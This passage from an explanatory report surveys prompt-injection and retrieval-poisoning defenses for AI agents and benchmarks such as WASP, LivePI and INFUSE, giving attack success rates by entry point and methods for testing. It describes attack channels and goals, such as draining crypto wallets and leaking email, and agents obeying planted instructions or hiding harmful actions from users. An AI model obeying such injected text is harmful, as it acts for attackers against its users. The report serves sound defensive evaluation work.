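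The chance of keeping a malicious document provably becomes very small as the number of documents grows, assuming that at most a fifth of them are malicious and that the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes. If the checker were perfect, the method would work as long as fewer than half of the documents were malicious.

ReliabilityRAG argues that high search rankings are hard for attackers to reach, because search engines have been improving their defenses against manipulation for more than two decades. The earlier RobustRAG paper doesn't treat rank as reliable, because attackers can manipulate it. The campaigns Zscaler found support that caution, since those attackers had raised their sites' search rankings to reach agents. Rank is probably safer as a tie-breaker, as ReliabilityRAG uses it here, than as the main evidence.

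Another approach compares the retrieved passages' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their content. In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) form many small groups of passages and choose a group close to most of the others. On one dataset, MS MARCO, with 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned, attacks succeeded 1% of the time and accuracy was 71%. The researchers designed the method to counter false content, not prompt injection.

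Their guarantee requires more than half the groups to contain no poisoned text. With *K* texts, *ε* of them poisoned, and groups of *n*, the condition is

*C(K − ε, n) > ½ C(K, n)*,

where *C(a, b)* is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With ten texts and two poisoned, groups of two meet the condition, because 28 of the 45 groups are clean. Groups of three don't, because only 56 of 120 are clean. The guarantee also limits how far the poisoned texts can shift the combined embedding, which is different from proving that the answer is correct.

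False and true statements can have similar embeddings. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) gives the example of one document that places Mount Everest in Spain and another that places it between Nepal and Tibet. Both are about the mountain's location, so a retrieval system has no good basis for choosing between them. The paper concludes that a defense against this kind of false document has to work later, when the model writes the answer.

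### Voting among language-model agents

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) states that most systems with several language-model agents don't account for malicious members. It describes an exception, Trusted MultiLLMN, which gives agents with better reputations more weight in a vote.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that groups of language-model agents often tolerate more bad members than the classical limit, which is fewer than one-third. In their first experiment, seven agents answered questions and revised their answers after seeing one another's. Although six were "malicious", the group got 90% of math questions and 80% of safety questions right when every agent could communicate with every other.

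This doesn't contradict the proof by Lamport, Shostak and Pease. The malicious agents were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and many of them gave correct first answers. If all six had started with wrong answers, only one-seventh of the first answers (14.3%) would have been correct, but on the math questions 62.9% were. An agent that is simply mistaken can also switch to a better answer when it sees one, which an attacker would have no reason to let an agent do.

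Zheng and colleagues then built a voting method that gives more weight to confident agents. One version asks each agent to state its confidence. With six malicious agents and all agents connected, it got 90% of math questions right but only 30% of safety questions. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) argues that this method relies on malicious agents to report their confidence honestly, and has the receiving agent calculate the confidence instead.

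The other version estimates confidence from a model's internal activity. It got every question right, even when all six bad agents started with wrong answers. But each task had only ten questions, which the researchers chose because strong models usually answered them correctly and weak ones didn't. A perfect score on ten questions is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 31%. The method also needs access to every voter's internal activity, so the office assistant couldn't use it to judge the contractor's agent.

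## Testing the defended agent at every entry point

A company that adds several of these defenses to the office assistant still has to test whether they protect it. Most published success rates come from one entry point, one harness and one set of attacks, so an assessor can't use them to fill in the seven rows of the assistant's map. The assessor has to attack the finished agent through the entry point in each row.

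### What to ask for

A useful test runs each task under four conditions.

| | Without the defense | With the defense |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | How often the agent completes the task | What the defense costs |
| Attack | How dangerous the entry point is | What danger remains |

The runs without an attack show whether a defense has simply made the agent useless.

The harmful goal should be the same at every entry point, because otherwise a low attack success rate may only mean that one goal was harder to reach. For the office assistant, the goal could be a payment to an account that the tester controls. The tester tries to cause that payment through each entry point, such as an email, a web page or a stored document, once with a planted instruction and once with a false account number. The temperature sensor can't cause a payment, so the tester needs a second goal for it. That goal could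 be switching off the cooling, which can also be tested at other entry points because a false temperature could arrive in an email or in a message from the contractor's agent. The benchmarks described below test planted instructions, so the assessor has to request the false-data runs separately.

With a result for each entry point, the assessor can calculate whether a defense carries over. If *A₀(c)* is the attack success rate at entry point *c* without the defense and *A₁(c)* is the rate with it, the protection is

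*1 − A₁(c) / A₀(c)*,

which is 1 if the defense stops everything and 0 if it makes no difference. A defense carries over if this number stays about the same at the other entry points.

The tester should also give the agent the harmful goal as an ordinary user request. Hofer and colleagues note that AgentDojo includes this control. If the agent can't do something when its user asks, its failure to do it for an attacker doesn't show that the defense worked.

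The attacks should come from someone who can study the defended agent and try again. Hofer and colleagues compared two automated ways of improving an attack on the small open model Qwen3-4B. TAP, which has a language model rewrite the attack after each failure, succeeded 45.2% of the time. GCG, which uses the target's internal calculations to adjust individual tokens, succeeded 24.1% of the time. Attacks optimized on small open models did not work on GPT-5, but TAP sometimes succeeded when it searched against GPT-5 directly. A tester who uses attacks prepared on another model could therefore underestimate the risk.

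The number of attempts limits what a good result can prove. Suppose a tester makes 30 independent attempts at one entry point and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of that result is *(1 − p)³⁰*. Setting this to 5% gives

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095*,

so a true rate of up to 9.5% is still plausible. (The limit of about 12% given earlier for ChannelGuard's 30 attempts uses a stricter cutoff of 2.5%.) Bringing the limit below 1% takes 299 attempts without a success, or 2,093 across the assistant's seven entry points. Sending the same text 30 times doesn't count as 30 independent attempts, and the limit applies only to attacks of the kind the tester used.

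### Starting an attack and finishing it

How a test defines a successful attack can change the result as much as the defense does. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested web agents on working copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site where programmers share code. The attacker could post an issue or a comment, as any visitor could, but couldn't change the rest of the page. The attacker had 21 harmful goals, such as deleting the user's project or changing the email address on the user's account. Combining each goal with two harmless user requests and two styles of injection made 84 cases.

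They measured the attacks' success in two ways. A language model judged whether the agent had begun to follow the attacker, and a program checked whether the website ended up in the state the attacker wanted. The table shows four of the agents.

| Agent | Began to follow the attacker | Completed the attacker's goal | Completed the user's task under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |
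| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.6% | 0.0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o with a warning in its system prompt | 16.7% | 0.0% | 86.9% |

Attackers diverted o1 in 72 of 84 cases but achieved their goal in only 14. Most of the goals took several steps, and agents often clicked the wrong thing or went back to the user's task. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence". It is little reassurance to someone deploying a current model, because more capable agents make fewer of these mistakes.

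The table shows zero completed attacks for both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o with a warning, but the two agents behaved differently. GPT-4o-mini began to follow the attacker in more than half of the cases and completed less than a third of its users' tasks, so it was probably too weak to complete the attacks. GPT-4o with a warning seldom followed the attacker and still completed most of its users' tasks. An assessor who counted only completed attacks would rate the two agents equally.

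The early measure can also exaggerate an improvement. When the researchers moved o1's operating instructions from the system message to a separate developer message, the share of cases in which it began to follow the attacker fell from 85.7% to 58.3%, but the number of completed attacks fell only from 14 to 13. Completed attacks measure present danger better, though the early measure gives some warning of what might happen after an upgrade to a stronger model.

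### The same text in two places

Earlier comparisons of attacks in tool results and tool descriptions could not isolate the effect of position, because the attacks also differed in wording. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave agents a tool that the attacker controlled and put identical text either in its description or in the result it returned. They kept the user's task, the harness and the test for success the same. They made 6,830 attempts on 13 models, using AgentDojo's banking, travel, messaging and office tasks.

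| Model | Attack success, text in the result | Attack success, text in the description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| Average of all 13 models | 37.5% | 31.5% |

GPT-5.4 resisted all 403 attempts through tool results. By the calculation above, the true success rate for this attack is below 1%. But the same text succeeded 29.4% of the time when it was in a description. A long run of failed attacks at one entry point can therefore be good evidence that the agent resists the attack there without being evidence that it resists the same attack elsewhere.

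Changing the entry point also changed which models looked safer. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models (44.9%), the model that was safer at one entry point was less safe at the other. A company that chose between two models by testing only tool results would often choose differently after also testing descriptions.

For most of the models, though, testing only tool results did not miss a large weakness. It understated the rate at a model's weaker entry point by a median of 1.4 percentage points. The average was 9.1 points, but it falls to 2.1 without Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4. Neither entry point was more dangerous for every model.

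Earlier tests of a model can help a tester decide which entry point to test first. Sakib and colleagues used a model's results on three groups of tasks to predict which entry point would be riskier in the fourth, and were right in 76.9% of cases. Because the study covered only 13 models, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 60% to 92%. The pattern did not carry over from one company's models to another's.

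They then tested three defenses on the banking tasks with three models.

| Defense | Attack success, results | Attack success, descriptions | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Delimiters around outside text | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Filter that withholds tools | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

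By the formula above, repeating the request gave a protection of 0.43 for tool results and −0.07 for descriptions. The small negative number may be chance, but there is no sign that the protection carried over to descriptions. That makes sense, because the harness repeats the request after a tool result, while the description has been in the context since the start.

The filter protected both entry points by removing tools before the agent could use them, but the agents completed fewer than half as many tasks with it as without it.

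Sakib and colleagues caution that they tested two entry points and one main family of attack texts. The defense results cover three models and one group of tasks. They also kept the attack text fixed, so an attacker who adapted it to each entry point might do better at both.

### Seven channels into one working agent

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested more channels on a more realistic system in *LivePI*. They ran the personal agent OpenClaw on a real server with working email, chat, web access and a cryptocurrency wallet that held a small balance. The attacker had five possible goals, including sending the user's private emails to a stranger, disabling the firewall and transferring cryptocurrency. The benchmark has 169 cases. Attacks arrived through three group-chat services, email, a file on the server, links to code repositories, and Gist, a site where programmers post short texts.

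| Channel | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats (three services) | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| File on the server | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Repository links | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gist | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

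Every group-chat attack succeeded on every model. Zhao and colleagues inspected the software and found that OpenClaw labeled messages from group members as "user", while tool results had a separate label. A stranger in the chat therefore had the same standing as the agent's owner, even if the stranger's account had never been linked to the agent and couldn't message it privately. The office assistant's harness also gives the contractor's agent the "user" label.

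The label may be only part of the explanation. The group-chat attacks gave the agent a direct order, while the attacks through email, files and Gist used ten forms that were more disguised. A tester could settle this by sending the same messages under a different label.

The totals in the last row depend heavily on how many cases each channel has. Claude Opus 4.6 looks safest at 10.7% (18 successes in 169 cases), and 15 of those successes came from group chats. If each of the seven channels counted equally, its rate would be about 50%. Neither rate predicts how often a particular company's agent will fail, because attackers don't spread their attempts evenly and can choose to use the group chat. Four repository cases are too few for a reliable rate.

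Zhao and colleagues then added two layers of defense. The first looks for known attack patterns in the input before the model reads it. The second checks each tool call and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person for review, based on the tool's arguments and what happened earlier in the session. The second layer also includes seven rules that the researchers wrote for this setup, such as one to protect the wallet's credentials.

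With GPT-5.3-Codex, successful attacks fell from 46 to zero across all the channels. The check on tool calls doesn't depend on where an attack came from, so the result is consistent with such checks working across entry points. But the researchers wrote the rules to match the benchmark's goals, reran the same attacks rather than letting an attacker adapt, and tested the defense on only one model. They also counted an attack as stopped if the harness sent the action to a person, who would still have to reject it.

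On 123 ordinary tasks, the defense sent 8 of 899 tool calls for review and blocked one. This suggests that it seldom interrupts ordinary work, although these figures don't show how many tasks the agent completed. Zhao and colleagues point out that their custom rules didn't cover many of the tools in those tasks, and that a company with more rules could see more interruptions.

### Files, terminals and different harnesses

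*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work through a terminal. The researchers gave the agents 40 tasks, such as fixing a bug or setting up a server, and used 56 kinds of attack in file names, file contents, configuration files, archives and terminal output. For almost every model, they also ran each task without an attack. Across 19 models, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, and the share of tasks completed fell from 63.2% without attacks to 51.3% with them.

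An assessor needs both the runs and the completion rates, as two of the results show. GPT-5 obeyed the attacker in 26.3% of runs but completed the user's task in 94.3% of them, so its users would usually have received finished work and had little reason to suspect an attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, at 3.2%, but a spending limit cut many of its runs short, so Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating that rate as a sign of resistance.

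They compared five defenses with five models, on 20 attacks and up to 10 tasks where agents had been especially vulnerable.

| Defense | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Instructions to ignore orders in outside data, repeated after every result | 14.3% |
| Labeled delimiters around each result | 25.7% |
| Paraphrasing each result | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard, a guard model | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard, a guard model | 44.0% |

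The repeated instructions worked best, but their effect on ordinary tasks varied by model. The share of tasks completed rose by 42.4 percentage points with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and fell by 16.9 points with Gemma 3 12B. Paraphrasing slightly increased attack success with two of the models. The guard models, trained to detect harmful chat messages, missed many instructions hidden in files and terminal output.

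The delimiters helped much more here than in the banking tests by Sakib and colleagues, where attack success through tool results barely changed. The models, tasks and wording of the reminders all differed, so neither result can replace a test of the assistant itself. The researchers chose the tasks for their high attack success, so the 58.2% baseline does not estimate ordinary risk. With four of the models, they tested the instructions, delimiters and paraphrasing on only seven tasks, so some comparisons mix different sets of cases.

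Nguyen and colleagues tested CaMeL and Progent, the two defenses that restrict an agent's actions, in separate tests. The original versions check structured tool calls, but the agents in INFUSE write free-form terminal commands, so the researchers built simplified versions that check those commands. They compared attack success with and without these versions on the same 200 combinations of task and attack.

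| Model | No defense | CaMeL-style rules | Progent-style rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% |

Neither version reduced attack success by more than chance could explain, and the only clear change was an increase for Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the Progent-style rules. Those rules also cut GPT-4o-mini's completed tasks from 54.0% to 17.0%. This may be partly because many attacks asked for ordinary-looking changes, such as a lower version number in a project file, which use the same commands as legitimate work. Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion to these terminal versions, so it doesn't contradict the original results for structured tools. The results show that a developer who rebuilds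 a defense for another kind of agent has to test it again.

Meta-SecAlign, a defense based on training the model, did better. It reduced attack success from 25.8% to 11.5% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model (a 55% reduction) and from 29.6% to 7.8% on a 70-billion-parameter one (74%), with 400 combinations tested per model. A trained model keeps its protection in any harness, though these tests did not use attacks adapted to the defense.

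The harness can change whether an attack succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 successful attacks and repeated each with the same model and task in two commercial coding harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. Part of this drop may be due to incompetence, as in *WASP*, since GPT-4o-mini completed only 20.5% of its tasks in Claude Code and 13.6% in Codex CLI. The 22.4% also isn't an overall success rate for those products, because it excludes attacks that failed in the original harness but might have worked in the other two.

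In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, attacks succeeded in 25% of tasks on average across six models, and minor changes to the interface or context could double that rate. An assessor should therefore test the version of the agent that the company will run, and retest it after an update.

The measured attack success rate also depends on the judge. In INFUSE, GPT-4o-mini read the record of each run and decided whether the attack had succeeded. People who checked a sample found 60 successful attacks, 24 of which GPT-4o-mini had missed. The sample deliberately included difficult cases, so the miss rate across all runs is probably lower. A majority vote of three models from different companies agreed with people much more closely. When an attack leaves a trace, such as a payment or a changed file, using a program to check for that trace avoids much of this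 problem.

### Human attackers

Automated tests can miss attacks that a determined person would find. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and didn't reveal it in its reply to the user.

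Attackers succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on agents that called tools, 3.13% on agents that operated a screen, and 2.51% on coding agents. The order varied by model. Claude Opus 4.5 was more vulnerable when it operated a screen (1.1%) than when it called tools (0.6%), and so was Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2% versus 8.9%).

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest overall attack success rate, at 0.5% per attempt, but at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the results. The scenario count is more useful to a company facing an attacker who can keep trying.

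An attack counts as successful only if the assistant takes the harmful action and doesn't mention it to the user, so success rates are lower than rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its success rate of 8.5%. A user whose assistant pays a thief still loses the money if the assistant mentions the payment afterwards, so an assessor should count harmful actions separately from successful attacks.

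The competition also favored the attackers because they could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which an outsider usually wouldn't. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn with the agent. They also note that a few skilled people strongly influenced the results and that participants could choose which models and scenarios to attack.

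The attacks that worked best mostly differed from one kind of agent to another. Only one strategy was among the three most successful for more than one kind. An agent that operates a screen could therefore look safer than it is when tested with a collection of attacks on coding agents.

Whether an attack works on other models also depends on the model used to develop it. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others, while none that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus. Many attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them on the original model, so some of the drop between harnesses in INFUSE could be ordinary variation between runs.

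### What the laboratories report

AI companies publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic has reported separate results for coding, computer use (operating a whole desktop) and browser use, tested against attackers who adapt to the model. The table gives figures from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, which summarizes the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model.

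| Model | Computer use, one attempt | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 80.4% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 55.4% | 4.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.43% | 0.68% | 0.0% |

The table shows a large improvement in both the browser and computer-use tests. It also shows how much of the older models' browser protection came from safeguards outside the model. The two tests may count attempts differently, so the table can't show which setting is safer.

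Later results are also low. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that the model's attack success rate in coding was 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The attackers had 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes, but also that Opus 5.5 is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

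These categories describe kinds of agent rather than entry points. A browser result is some evidence about the office assistant's web pages, but little evidence about the assistant's notes or the contractor's messages, which enter the context under other labels.

### Combining the results

Once the assessor has a rate for each entry point, they can estimate the risk to the whole agent. The following invented rates give the chance that one attempt with a planted instruction causes a payment to the attacker.

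| Entry point | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Email | 2% |
| Web pages | 1% |
| Document store | 2% |
| Contractor's agent | 20% |
| Tool descriptions | 5% |
| Notes | 3% |

The average is 5.5%, which sounds fairly low. But if an attacker makes one attempt at each entry point and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success is

*1 − (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.97) = 0.299*,

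or about 30%.

Independence is a strong assumption, because the same model processes every input and the same trick may work at several entry points. Without it, the combined chance could range from 20%, if the other attacks succeeded only when the one through the contractor's agent did, to 33%, if no two attacks ever succeeded together. Either way, most of the risk comes from the weakest entry point. Assuming independence, reducing the contractor's rate from 20% to 2% would lower the combined chance from 30% to 14%, while halving the other five rates would lower it only to 25%.

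A tester can avoid the assumption by running complete rounds, each with one attempt at each of the six entry points. If 30 independent rounds pass without a success, the earlier calculation applies to whole rounds, and the chance that a round contains at least one success is probably below 9.5%. The attempts within a round don't have to be independent. This works only if the tester restores the assistant's notes and document store after every attempt, since text left behind by one attack could cause the next one to succeed.
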